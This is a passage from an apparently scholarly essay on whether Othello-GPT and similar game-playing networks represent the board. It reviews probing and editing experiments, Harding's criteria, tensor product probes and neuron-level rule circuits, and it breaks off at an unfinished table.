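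Davis and colleagues measured success by how much probability the network gave to moves that were legal on the edited board. Edits using linear probes, whose directions are trained directly on the board, succeeded 88% of the time. Edits using features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to break an activation vector into a few separate features chosen from a large stock, succeeded only 41% of the time. This was worse than one might have expected, because the features were meant to correspond to single concepts and so to allow cleaner edits.

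They also found that the residual stream depends on the current position and not on the order of moves that produced it. The same edit should then work however the position was reached. Ward counted this kind of constancy in favour of calling a state a representation. They found, too, that the probe weights for a white knight are roughly the sum of those for "white" and those for "knight". The codes therefore have structure, but it relates kinds of piece to one another and has nothing to do with how the squares are arranged.

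### Boards that probes can read but networks may not use

Davis and colleagues call the difference between reading a state and writing to it a "causal gap." Several board-game experiments suggest that such gaps exist.

Hazineh and Zhang trained a series of Othello networks, the smallest with a single layer, and found linearly readable board states in all of them, but the networks used these states only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which describes the same project, replaces Li and colleagues' repeated edits with an edit to one layer at a time, which makes it easier to find the layers where the board state matters. The middle layers were the most important.

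Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, changed the rules of Othello while keeping the network and its training the same. In one variant, players place discs as usual but never flip any. Every game then fills in the same chequered pattern, so the colour of a disc follows from its square. A network that tracks which squares are full doesn't also need to track colours, yet a probe can still read them. In another variant, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and flips still happen but are much rarer. A third variant combines this placement rule with no flips. Probes read the board well in every variant, but each simplification made the board harder to edit, even in a variant where the next move still depends on the whole board.

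That last result is hard to interpret, because a failed edit could mean that the network doesn't use the board or that the edit used the wrong direction. A second experiment by Brodjian and colleagues shows that the second explanation is plausible. They trained networks to predict what an observer would see as two discs moved around a simulated space. Edits based on probes for the discs' exact positions failed. They then trained a separate program to produce an activation vector from a description of the positions, and replaced the network's own vector at one layer with the result. This changed the predictions as intended. A failed edit is therefore only weak evidence that a network doesn't use the information, although a successful edit is good evidence that it does.

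The same caution applies to the most negative result in chess. Balogh and Jelasity had a program play White against their networks and try to provoke illegal replies. One version chose the legal move that made the decoded board least accurate. If the network used that board to choose its moves, this should have caused many illegal replies. Against a network trained only to predict the next token in 10 million random games, this version provoked an illegal reply in 54% of games. Random moves did so in 67%, and moves chosen directly to make an illegal reply likely did so in 97%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their 24 networks the decoded board has no causal role in predicting the next token.

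Their probes read only the last layer, though, which is followed only by the final linear step. The Othello networks seem to use the board mostly in their middle layers. By the last layer, they may have finished using it, and a probe could be reading what is left over. The result shows that a readable board at the end of a network isn't evidence that the network uses it. It doesn't conflict with Karvonen's successful edits to earlier layers.

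### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) turns these concerns into three criteria for when part of a language model represents a property of its input. The part's activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property by indicating one thing when another is true. Harding explains how to test all three criteria with probes and interventions.

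Othello-GPT does well by these criteria. Garg's figures show that its activations carry information about flips, the part of the board that is hardest to infer from the moves. The edits show that later layers use this information and that misrepresentation is possible in at least one sense. When researchers switch f5 to black while the game record still implies white, the network predicts moves that suit the edited board. These mistakes make sense as the result of being wrong about f5.

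Such an error is artificial, since it happens only because someone interfered. Harding's criterion requires that misrepresentation be possible, and an artificial error is enough to show that it is. Explaining the illegal moves a network makes without interference would require showing that its board state was wrong beforehand.

Harding's three criteria are stricter than a demand for accurate probes, but they don't exclude detectors. A firing pin's position carries information about the trigger, and the gun uses that information. If a jolt releases the pin, the gun fires as though someone had pulled the trigger. Calling this a misrepresentation rather than a malfunction assumes that the pin is a representation, and the criteria don't settle whether it is.

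### Why a set of detectors would pass

Othello-GPT contains the clearest example of a detector that passes both tests. Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network records that a square is empty. When a player moves to a4, for example, attention in the first layer copies the move to the streams of later moves. The copied signal points almost directly away from the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 across the 60 playable squares (−1 would be exactly opposite). So "empty" on a4 amounts to a4 not having appeared in the game record so far.

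This state is a clear example of a detector, because a single event triggers it regardless of how the square relates to others. Yet a probe can already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step, and erasing a disc by pushing towards "empty" was the most successful edit in the table, with 0.02 errors. A plain detector can therefore score very well on both decoding and editing.

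The codes for "mine" and "theirs" are more complicated, because the network has to take account of flips. But the tests are no better at distinguishing detectors from maps in their case. Let $A$ be any matrix that has an inverse. Suppose an engineer changed Othello-GPT so that its residual stream held $Ax$ wherever it now holds $x$, and changed every set of weights $W$ that reads from the stream to $WA^{-1}$. Then

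$$(WA^{-1})(Ax) = Wx,$$

so every later component would receive the same input as before. (The engineer would have to adjust the rescaling steps as well.) A new probe would be just as accurate as the old one, and adding $Ap_d$ would have the same effect that adding $p_d$ has now. But $A$ can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the codes for c4 and c5 could move close together or far apart. Neither probe accuracy nor the error rate after edits would change at all.

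The argument depends on letting the engineer adapt the later layers, as the secret agent adapted to the cut-up map. But the two tests never disturb the arrangement of the codes. They examine one square at a time and would give the same results for any arrangement. Li and colleagues plotted the arrangement of their probes' weights and saw something like a grid, but neither the probe accuracies nor the edits depend on that arrangement.

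### Is that enough for representation?

Some philosophers would accept all of this and still say that Othello-GPT represents the board. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) draw on research into networks' internal states to argue that large language models satisfy key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. (On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function.) On an informational or causal theory, covariation and use are most of what representation requires. If a state carries information about f5 and the system acts on that information, it matters little whether the state for f5 has any particular relation to the state for e5.

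This position is stronger for Othello-GPT than for a gun, because a firing pin has one effect while the state for f5 contributes to many different predictions. In the example position, a white disc on f5 makes c5, d3 and d7 legal. With other discs on the board, the same state would support other moves or none. A researcher needs to know the rest of the board and the rules of Othello to predict what an edit to f5 will do, and can then predict it almost perfectly. Describing the state as being about f5 therefore helps explain what the network does, whereas Ramsey's complaint was that calling the pin a representation of the trigger doesn't help explain the gun.

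Ramsey could reply that feeding into many decisions doesn't turn a relay into a representation. The lamps in the earlier example could also feed into many decisions, and someone who knew the wiring could predict them all. This is a good reply to the claim that the states are map-like, because varied use doesn't give the lamps a board-like arrangement. It is less convincing as a reply to the claim that they are representations of some kind. If we can't briefly say what a state does without mentioning the square it tracks, then its content seems to explain part of what the state does. Someone who agrees with Miłkowski that there are other genuine kinds of representation could reasonably accept the states as representations without showing that they are map-like.

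Another reply changes the question from representation to understanding. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property of a target if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, is connected to the target by stable principles, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a finite description of it is shorter than a list of all the data and predicts much better than chance, so memorised training data don't count. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard, though typically through many locally reliable fragments rather than a few general principles. He calls this the "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis".

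Othello-GPT looks like a good candidate for understanding. It predicts legal moves in games that begin with an opening it never saw, and its board states connect to the game stably enough for researchers to edit them. But the definition requires an internal *model*, and whether sixty-four separate states count as one is close to the original question. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, so he could count them as a model when they work together with the rules in the later layers. Then both a network with a map and a network with separate states and thousands of rules about particular lines of squares could understand Othello to some extent.

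## Looking for structure among the decoded squares

Whether sixty-four separate states amount to a model of the board depends partly on how they relate to one another. Several teams have looked for board-like relations among Othello-GPT's codes, and some of their plots look a lot like a board. But "board structure" can mean three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

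### Contents, layout and transitions

The *contents* of a position are the facts about which disc is on which square. A list of 64 entries in any order can record these facts. Probes and edits have already shown that Othello-GPT's activations record them too.

The *layout* is the set of spatial relations among the squares. The square f5 is next to g5 and on a diagonal with d3, whatever discs they hold. The checklist's third test is whether relations among a network's codes mirror these spatial relations.

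The *transitions* are the ways one position leads to the next. *MetaOthello* defines a game by a starting board, a validation rule that lists the legal moves on any board, and an update rule $U$ that gives the board after a move. Freeborn similarly treats the target as a process that updates boards, not as a single board.

It's tempting to think that a network whose board is readable at every move must also share the transitions. In one sense it does. Suppose a probe $\varphi$ reads the activation vector $x_t$ correctly after every move $m_t$. Then

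$$\varphi(x_{t+1}) = B_{t+1} = U(m_{t+1}, B_t) = U(m_{t+1}, \varphi(x_t)),$$

so the decoded boards follow one another exactly as the rules require. But this would be true even if the network worked out every board from scratch, so it adds nothing to the finding about contents. Evidence about transitions has to come from how the network computes a board, or from relations between successive activation vectors.

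Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied successive vectors in games that contain illegal moves. Linear probes on the activations after the fifth layer could tell legal moves from illegal ones. They could also distinguish a move onto an occupied square, a move that outflanks nothing, and a move that only the opponent could have made. The team then measured the length of each step through activation space,

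$$d_t = \lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert,$$

and compared it with the usual length at that point in 2,000 legal games. Their detector looks for steps that become unusually short from the suspect move onward. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 76% for moves that outflank nothing and 60% for moves onto occupied squares.

So a relation between successive vectors carries some information about the rules, but the correlation is weak, and Cao and colleagues leave causal claims for later work. It is also unclear what the short steps would correspond to in the game, since *MetaOthello* defines no board for a sequence that contains an illegal move. The steps may only register that the input has become unfamiliar, which would make them a detector. Most of the search for structure has concerned the layout instead.

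### A plot that looks like a board

Each probe has a list of weights for its square, which can be treated as a point in space. In the 2023 essay in The Gradient, Kenneth Li plotted the board's 64 points in three dimensions and joined those for neighbouring squares with lines. Li chose the dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points are most spread out. The lines form a grid on a curved sheet, which Li compared to a "draped cloth on a ball". The plot for an untrained copy of the network shows no such sheet.

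This is better evidence than a projection chosen to fit the board, because the analysis doesn't use information about which point belongs to which square. But Li and colleagues are more cautious about the contrast between trained and untrained networks. In an appendix to the original paper, they describe the plot for the untrained network as a jumbled version of the grid, and the plots for trained networks as only somewhat clearer. They suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares.

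Such correlations could produce a grid even if the network itself has no grid structure. Othello moves flip whole lines of discs, so neighbouring squares often have the same contents. If a probe can't find direct evidence of what is on c4, it can still beat chance by using traces of what is on c5 and d4. Its weights for c4 will then resemble the weights for those two squares.

Another problem with the plots of the non-linear probes is that distances between their points are not distances between directions in Othello-GPT. The points come from the probe's second layer, which takes the probe's own intermediate values as input rather than the network's activations.

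Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by plotting Nanda and colleagues' linear probes. In only two dimensions, the probes form a clearer grid than Li's, and its rows and columns are roughly straight. Beckmann and Queloz base an "argument from isomorphism" on this grid. They point out that an ordinary program might store one square at memory address 1000 and its neighbour at address 5000, and handle spatial relations with separate rules. Othello-GPT could have scattered its codes in the same way, but apparently it didn't.

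Many board-game programs number the squares' addresses so that adding 1 moves one column to the right and adding 8 moves one row down. They can then follow a diagonal by repeatedly adding 9. Shuffling the addresses would make such a program follow the wrong lines. Its memory is map-like because its arithmetic depends on how they are arranged, and a plot of the addresses alone wouldn't show this dependence. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they didn't test whether Othello-GPT relies on the arrangement of its decoded squares, and that the probing method may have contributed to that arrangement.

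### Seven networks compared with one another

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that plots like Li's can't measure how meaningful an arrangement is. They trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello games and compared their internal states. For a pair of models, they collected the final-layer vectors $F_1$ and $F_2$ and looked for the linear map that brings one set closest to the other:

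$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W} \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert.$$

Researchers developed this technique to match the vocabularies of different languages. The supervised version uses pairs of vectors that come from the same point in the same game, taken from 1,000 games. The unsupervised version uses no pairs; a second network classifies vectors as mapped or real, and training adjusts the map until that network can't distinguish them. Yuan and Søgaard then measured the cosine similarity of the aligned vectors, which is 100% when two vectors point the same way. It ranged from 69.2% to 97.2% across seven pairings of models.

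Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence that language models learn the board's layout than the earlier probes provided. But they compared the models with one another and not with a board. Two models that recorded only the number of moves played, or the last few moves, might also align well, and the comparison included no untrained or deliberately simple models to rule this out. The aligned models were also poor players because they had learned from only 20,000 games. On random games, their most probable move was illegal between 24% and 38% of the time, so they didn't share an accurate board that they used reliably.

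Yuan and Søgaard also looked for spatial relations directly. They took a model's most probable move and found the moves with the most similar codes. In the examples they discuss from their two best models, the move with the most similar code was to an adjacent square. These codes stand for moves, however, not for what is on a square. The similarity could also arise because language models tend to give similar codes to words that appear in similar contexts, and neighbouring squares often become playable in similar positions. Similar codes might even cause errors. BART often failed because it predicted adjacent squares, especially after training on little data, as one would expect if it confused moves with similar codes.

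### One vector for each square and one for each colour

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, by Andrew Lee, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, is the most careful study of the layout. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 directions, and its design doesn't connect "mine on c4" with "theirs on c4" or with "mine on d4". Their factored probe must build all 192 directions from shared parts.

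The probe has a square embedding $r_s$ for each of the 64 squares, which stays the same whatever is on the square. It also has a colour embedding $f_c$ for each of "mine", "theirs" and "empty". A linear map $M$ turns the network's activation vector $x$ into a grid of numbers called the binding matrix, $B = M(x)$, which records which colour goes with which square. The score for colour $c$ on square $s$ is

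$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

Only the binding matrix changes from one position to the next. The idea comes from Paul Smolensky, who proposed in 1990 that neural networks could use tensor products to store which item fills which role.

A board with just two squares and two colours is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose c4 holds "mine" and d4 holds "theirs", and the embeddings are

$$r_{c4} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad r_{d4} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad f_{\text{mine}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad f_{\text{theirs}} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

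To bind a colour to a square, multiply each number in the square's vector by each number in the colour's vector. Adding the results for the two squares gives

$$B = r_{c4} f_{\text{mine}}^{\top} + r_{d4} f_{\text{theirs}}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For c4, the formula gives a score of 1 for "mine" and 0 for "theirs". For d4, the scores are reversed. The probe reads both squares correctly.

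Now bring the two squares closer together by changing $r_{d4}$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, so that its cosine similarity with $r_{c4}$ rises from 0 to 0.6. The same recipe gives

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right answers still score 1, but the wrong ones now score 0.6 instead of 0. The probe still reads the board correctly, but by a smaller margin, because each square's colour affects the other's score. In this example, closeness between squares causes interference and has no benefit.

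A different binding matrix removes the leak. With the same two closer squares, the matrix

$$B' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.75&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

gives exactly the original scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Since training also determines the map $M$ that produces the binding matrix, it could settle on either arrangement of the squares and read the board equally well. The same trick works for any matrix $A$ that has an inverse:

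$$(A r_s)^{\top} (A^{-\top} B) f_c = r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg note that their factors are not unique for this reason. The distances between square embeddings therefore depend partly on how training happened to split the factorization between the embeddings and the map.

### How much the squares share

The factored probe uses 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour, and decodes the board with 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 parameters, about 57.5% of the 98,304 in the ordinary linear probes.

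Most of that saving comes from redundancy in the ordinary probes, not from the structure of the board. An ordinary probe has three directions for each square, but the three probabilities must add up to 1, so two directions are enough. With two directions per square, ordinary probes need only 65,536 weights, and the factored probe saves about 14%.

The remaining saving is still evidence about the codes, because with 52 numbers for 64 squares, the squares can't all have independent codes. The probe also uses the same square embedding to distinguish empty squares from occupied ones and "mine" from "theirs". If the directions for those two distinctions were unrelated, a probe with so many shared parts should perform poorly.

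Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg checked whether any compression of the ordinary probes would do as well as the factored probe. They used a standard method to approximate the ordinary probes with fewer dimensions. With about as many parameters as the factored probe, the approximation was only 85% accurate, and it needed about 1.5 times as many to reach 99%. This supports the view that the codes have a structure of squares and colours. The comparison somewhat favours the factored probe, though, because it was trained for accuracy, while the approximation only compressed probes that had already been trained.

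Another version of the probe has separate vectors for rows and columns. If $u_i$ stands for row $i$ and $v_j$ for column $j$, the score is

$$\ell_{ij,c} = \langle T,\; u_i \otimes v_j \otimes f_c \rangle, \qquad T = M(x),$$

where $T$ is a three-dimensional block of numbers instead of a flat grid. In this version, c4 and d4 share a row vector, and c4 and c5 share a column vector. That sounds like a coordinate system, and it too can read the board almost perfectly. But with eight numbers for each row and eight for each column, there are 64 combinations, enough to give every square its own slot. The probe can then copy the ordinary probes without finding any relation among the squares.

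That seems to be what happened. The row vectors were almost perpendicular to one another, and so were the column vectors, so row 3 was no closer to row 4 than to row 8. At full size, the probe would do just as well on a board with shuffled rows and columns.

### Measuring the layout

The smaller probe, with 52 numbers per square, does show a board-like layout. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg plotted its square embeddings with a method that tries to preserve distances along a curved surface, and found a saddle shape with visible rows and columns. They also plotted the three colour embeddings and found one direction that separates "empty" from "mine" and "theirs", and another that separates "mine" from "theirs".

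Besides making plots, they took two measurements. For each square with *k* neighbours on the board, including diagonal ones, they found the *k* closest embeddings. About 60% of these belonged to real neighbours, and most of the rest belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. In a random arrangement, about 11% would belong to real neighbours.

For the other measurement, they sorted all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart they are. They then asked how well this predicts the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. They repeated the test on two artificial baselines:

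| What the probe was trained on | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real positions, with a random vector for each square and colour | 0.24 |
| Boards with every square filled at random | 0.03 |

The last figure is about what we would expect if there were no layout. There are 63 possible combinations of row gap and column gap, and sorting 2,016 unrelated numbers into 63 groups would explain about 3% of their variation by chance. So the probe's design doesn't create a layout by itself.

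The baseline that gave 0.24 used random vectors, so no relation among them could have mirrored the board. The layout came from the board positions, where neighbouring squares tend to have related contents. This confirms Li and colleagues' suspicion that correlations between neighbours can make a probe look like a board.

The gap between 0.24 and 0.54 is the best evidence so far that Othello-GPT's activations contribute to the layout. Training the probe the same way on different activations produced a much less board-like result, so the difference can't be due to the probe alone. But the 0.54 depends on how the codes are factored, and a different choice of $A$ in the equation above would change it without changing any score. The activations also contain information that the random vectors don't, such as the network's emerging predictions about legal moves, which also follow the lines of the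 board.

### Why the edits leave the question open

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also used the factored probe to edit the network. To change the colour on a square, they calculate the change they want in the binding matrix,

$$\Delta B = r_s (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^{\top},$$

and find the smallest change in the activation vector that would produce it. In the original two-square example, switching d4 to "mine" means adding

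$$\Delta B = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

after which both squares score 1 for "mine" and 0 for "theirs".

They edited every layer in 1,000 test positions and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. The errors were close to zero, even with several squares changed at once. They say this confirms that the probe captures causal mechanisms for predicting the next move. The result does confirm this for the directions the probe uses, but not for the layout of the squares.

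The reason is that, for any one square and colour, the factored probe is just a linear probe. Its score can be rewritten as

$$r_s^{\top} M(x) f_c = \tilde{w}_{s,c} \cdot x,$$

where $\tilde{w}_{s,c}$ is a single direction in the network's activation space. When the probe had 64 numbers per square, these directions matched the ordinary probes' directions almost perfectly, and with 56 the match was still close. Edits with the factored probe therefore make much the same changes to the activations as ordinary edits, which also left almost no errors.

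The match isn't surprising, because there may be only one set of directions to find. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the activations after the fifth layer, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they regard as chance. Guessing each square's usual contents should score higher, so the exact figure is puzzling. The result suggests that the network has no second linear copy of the board, though it doesn't rule out a non-linear one.

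The later layers receive only the edited activation vector. The square embeddings, the colour embeddings and the binding matrix are in the probe, so the later layers can't respond to them. Like the ordinary edits, these edits change only what is on a square, not how the codes are arranged.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg show that the codes *can* be factored, and that the result looks more like a board than it would by chance. They say they aren't claiming that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate parts for squares and colours.

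### Does the structure belong to the network?

In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin raises a more basic doubt about structural representations in brains. Some philosophers say that neuroscience explains behaviour by finding concrete mechanisms that contain such representations. Facchin replies that the representations should then be observable, like any other part of a mechanism. He looks for them in the responses of single neurons, in maps on the cortex and in activation spaces, and concludes that nobody has observed one. These philosophers must then either give up the representations or treat talk of maps in the brain as a convenient description, without claiming that it refers to real parts.

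In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that representations are as real as neurons because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them in the laboratory. Researchers can do the same with Othello-GPT's square states, using probes to observe them and edits to manipulate them. But someone could accept that these states are observed representations and still doubt that anyone has observed them forming a map of the board.

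Facchin's argument about activation spaces is the most relevant to plots of probe directions. Neuroscientists often find that similar stimuli produce similar patterns of activity, so that distances between patterns mirror differences between stimuli. But a brain region can be in only one pattern at a time, so Facchin argues that the patterns can't be parts of one vehicle the way dots are parts of a map. A set of possible patterns is abstract, and mechanisms don't have abstract parts.

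This argument does not apply to transformers, for two reasons. First, one activation vector contains codes for all 64 squares, so these codes are present together. Second, a transformer keeps the vectors for earlier moves while it processes later ones, so even the successive vectors that Cao and colleagues compared are present together, and attention can use both.

It's less obvious that the codes are parts, because a list of 512 numbers can be split into components in endlessly many ways. Facchin makes a similar complaint about the response of a single neuron, which has no privileged division into pieces. But the edits give a reason to prefer one division to another, since editing along some directions changes the predicted moves in the way the rules of Othello require, while editing along most directions doesn't.

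The distances between codes are harder to find in the network. Researchers calculated the table of 2,016 similarities from their probe. Facchin shows how a picture can mislead with the example of a statistical model, which looks like a map of its subject when drawn as circles and arrows but not when written as a formula. The computer that runs the model contains only voltages, which needn't be arranged like the drawing or the formula. Li's plot could also mislead, since Li drew the lines that make the grid so easy to see.

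Distances between probe directions can reflect something measurable, though. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that had to infer the average of a distribution, and trained probes that each detected one value between 300 and 700. A probe for one value also worked fairly well for nearby values. For more distant values, its performance fell at about the same rate as the similarity between the probes' directions. A researcher can read this pattern from the network, but the result doesn't show that the network uses it.

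Inside Othello-GPT, the overlap between directions plays the role of distance. This overlap affects what later neurons receive, so the layout may exist in the model as well as in the researchers' table. But the overlap could still be mere interference, like the leak in the two-square example.

A real layout can also help a system learn a task without contributing to its performance once trained. Facchin describes an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, who gave rats infrared sensors connected to the part of the brain that maps the body's surface. Rats whose connections followed the layout of that map learned to use the sensors faster than the others, but both groups eventually did equally well. Similarly, Othello-GPT's layout might have helped it learn the game but no longer help it play.

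In an appendix, Facchin separates two things that philosophers call structural representations. One is a single map-like vehicle whose parts mirror the parts of its target. The other is a vehicle that gets its content from its place in a larger set, where relations among the members mirror relations in the target. Facchin calls these vehicles "carriers of structural contents" and notes that even arbitrary symbols and detectors can qualify. The code for f5 could be one of them if its relations to the other 63 codes help make it about f5. That would explain what the code is about but not what it does in the network, which Ramsey's challenge requires us to explain.

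## Testing whether the structure is used

Neither Beckmann and Queloz nor Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether Othello-GPT's success depends on the board-like layout they found. The thermostat with its shapes in the wrong order suggests a relabelling test, which would scramble the relations among the codes while keeping each code distinct and tied to its square, then check whether the network still finds legal moves. But the result depends on how far the consumer is allowed to adapt, which is a serious problem, as a small example shows.

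### Three squares in a line

Suppose c4 is empty, d4 holds an opponent's disc, and e4 holds one of the player's own. The player can then play c4 and flip d4. Suppose also that the codes for the three squares have two numbers each:

$$c4 = (1, 1), \quad d4 = (2, 1), \quad e4 = (3, 1).$$

Adding the step $t = (1, 0)$ to a square's code gives the code of the square to its right.

One possible consumer has a rule list, with a separate line for each way of making a move legal. The relevant line here is "if (1, 1) is empty, (2, 1) is theirs and (3, 1) is mine, then c4 is legal". Another possible consumer has a step rule. It starts from an empty square, keeps adding $t$ for as long as the squares are "theirs", and counts the starting square as legal if there was at least one such square and the next one is "mine". Both consumers find c4, but only the step rule uses the arrangement of the codes,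 since the rule list would work equally well if the codes were (1, 1), (7, −2) and (0, 5).

If we now swap the codes for d4 and e4 and leave both consumers unchanged, both miss c4. The line in the rule list requires (2, 1) to be "theirs", but that code now belongs to e4, which is "mine", so the line doesn't apply. The step rule goes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), reaches "mine" without passing any of the opponent's discs, and stops.

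Now suppose someone rewrites the consumers to suit the new codes. The line in the rule list becomes "if (1, 1) is empty, (3, 1) is theirs and (2, 1) is mine". The step rule gets a key that lists (3, 1) as the square to the right of (1, 1), and (2, 1) as the one after that. With these changes, both consumers find c4 again.

| | Consumer left alone | Consumer rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | misses c4 | finds c4 |
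| Step rule | misses c4 | finds c4 |

Because the two rows are the same, the test doesn't distinguish a consumer that uses the layout from one that ignores it. The same is true of the thermostat and the cut-up map.

A further drawback of leaving the consumer unchanged is that swapping whole codes then only edits the contents of squares. A later layer that still treats (2, 1) as the code for d4 receives exactly what it would receive if someone had edited d4 to "mine" and e4 to "theirs". Such edits work whether or not the layout matters.

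### A network that learned two sets of names

An experiment in *MetaOthello* comes close to relabelling with a completely retrained consumer. Iago, a variant of Othello, has the same rules but scrambles which token stands for which square. A network trained only on Iago scored 0.994, and one trained only on ordinary Othello scored 0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for giving every possible move the same probability. The result is unsurprising, because the vectors for the tokens start out random, so the original labels carried no spatial information either.

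In the network that learned both games, the probe directions for ordinary Othello and for Iago had an average cosine similarity of about 0.03, no higher than for shuffled directions. The team then looked for the rotation that best aligned one set with the other. A rotation can move every vector, but it preserves the angles and distances among them. After rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. The shuffled figure is high because a rotation in 512 dimensions can partly align even unrelated vectors. The two sets of directions therefore have nearly the same internal geometry.

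The team also found a single rotation for the activations as a whole. They gave the network ordinary games, rotated its activations at one layer, and ran the remaining layers. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly when the rotation was applied at any layer except the last. Without the rotation, it scored −2.9, far worse than guessing.

The geometry of the codes therefore seems to come from the game rather than the names of the moves, as we would expect if the network used the geometry. But neighbouring squares have related contents in both games, which could produce the same geometry even if the network didn't use it. The later layers had also trained on both sets of codes, so the experiment doesn't show that they could handle unfamiliar codes in a familiar arrangement. Finally, the experiment preserved the relations among the codes, which a relabelling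 test has to disturb.

### One operation or many rules

The rule list and the step rule differ in how much repair they need. Othello's four centre squares are never empty, and the other 60 give 960 combinations of a square to play on, a direction, and a number of discs to flip. A complete rule list therefore has 960 lines, while the step rule needs only eight steps, one for each direction.

If someone scrambles all 64 codes, the rewritten list contains different codes but still has 960 lines, because it never relied on how the codes were arranged. The step rule was short because it did rely on the arrangement. After the scramble, its eight steps stop working, and in general no other eight steps can replace them, so the consumer also needs a 64-line key.

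It is therefore more useful to ask how the network finds legal moves when nothing has been scrambled. Its later layers might apply one operation that depends on spatial relations wherever it is needed on the board, or they might apply separate rules for each location. If they apply one operation, the layout of the codes helps to explain the network's success, and the operation is systematic in the way Shea requires. If they apply separate rules, the geometry of Othello is in those rules, and the codes could be plain detectors.

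"One operation" needs a fairly strict definition, though. If the 64 codes are linearly independent, some matrix will turn each square's code into the code of the square to its right, however the codes are arranged. That matrix may be just a table of neighbours written as numbers. A step should count as one operation if it is simpler than such a table, such as adding the same vector to every square's code, or if researchers can work it out from some squares and use it to predict the rest.

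Othello-GPT's design doesn't make it easy to learn one operation that is shared across squares. A transformer applies the same weights at every move in the game, but Othello-GPT has the states of all 64 squares in one vector, and nothing forces a layer to treat c4 the same way as f6. Leela applies the same weights to each square because each square has its own vector. Othello-GPT also can't repeat a step indefinitely, because it has only eight layers. Its board becomes readable about halfway through them, which leaves too few to go along a long line one square at a time.

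The model does have room for a list of rules, however. Each of its eight layers has a feed-forward network with 2,048 neurons, for a total of 16,384, so 960 rules would fit many times over. Even before examining the model's internals, we should expect a list to be the more likely solution.

### Neurons with rules for particular squares

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues found that many of Othello-GPT's neurons follow local decision rules. Singh and colleagues, who extended that research, describe one such neuron in the network's second layer. It fires when a player has just moved to A4 and discs are already on B4 and C4, and it pushes the network's states for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

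The player who has just moved is now the opponent, so any discs the move flipped are now "theirs". A move to A4 often flips discs along that row when B4 and C4 are occupied, but the neuron's rule doesn't depend on what colour those discs were. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the move flips nothing in that direction, and C4 may still be "mine". The rule is a useful guess, and other parts of the network have to correct it when it's wrong.

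*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the case study behind this example, argues that the network applies the A4 rule in every game. It also suggests that the network might compute the whole board by adding up many small circuits of this kind, but does not verify this. The A4 rule is defined for specific squares, so a move to A5 would need another rule.

Lin and colleagues also found neurons in later layers that respond to patterns of discs that make particular moves legal. These neurons look very much like lines in a rule list. Singh and colleagues automated the search for them by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree was a branching series of yes-or-no questions, at most four in a row, used to predict how strongly the neuron would fire. The questions were drawn from a set of 320 about what was on each square, which move came last, and which discs it flipped.

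In the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5 in Singh and colleagues' numbering), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The trees did better than a weighted sum of the same facts. This makes sense if the neurons respond to combinations, since a weighted sum can't capture an effect that occurs only when three conditions all hold.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these neurons in the way the trees suggest. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions that contained only that pattern with control positions that contained only the other.

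| Effect on the probability of the legal move | Pattern whose neurons they removed | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
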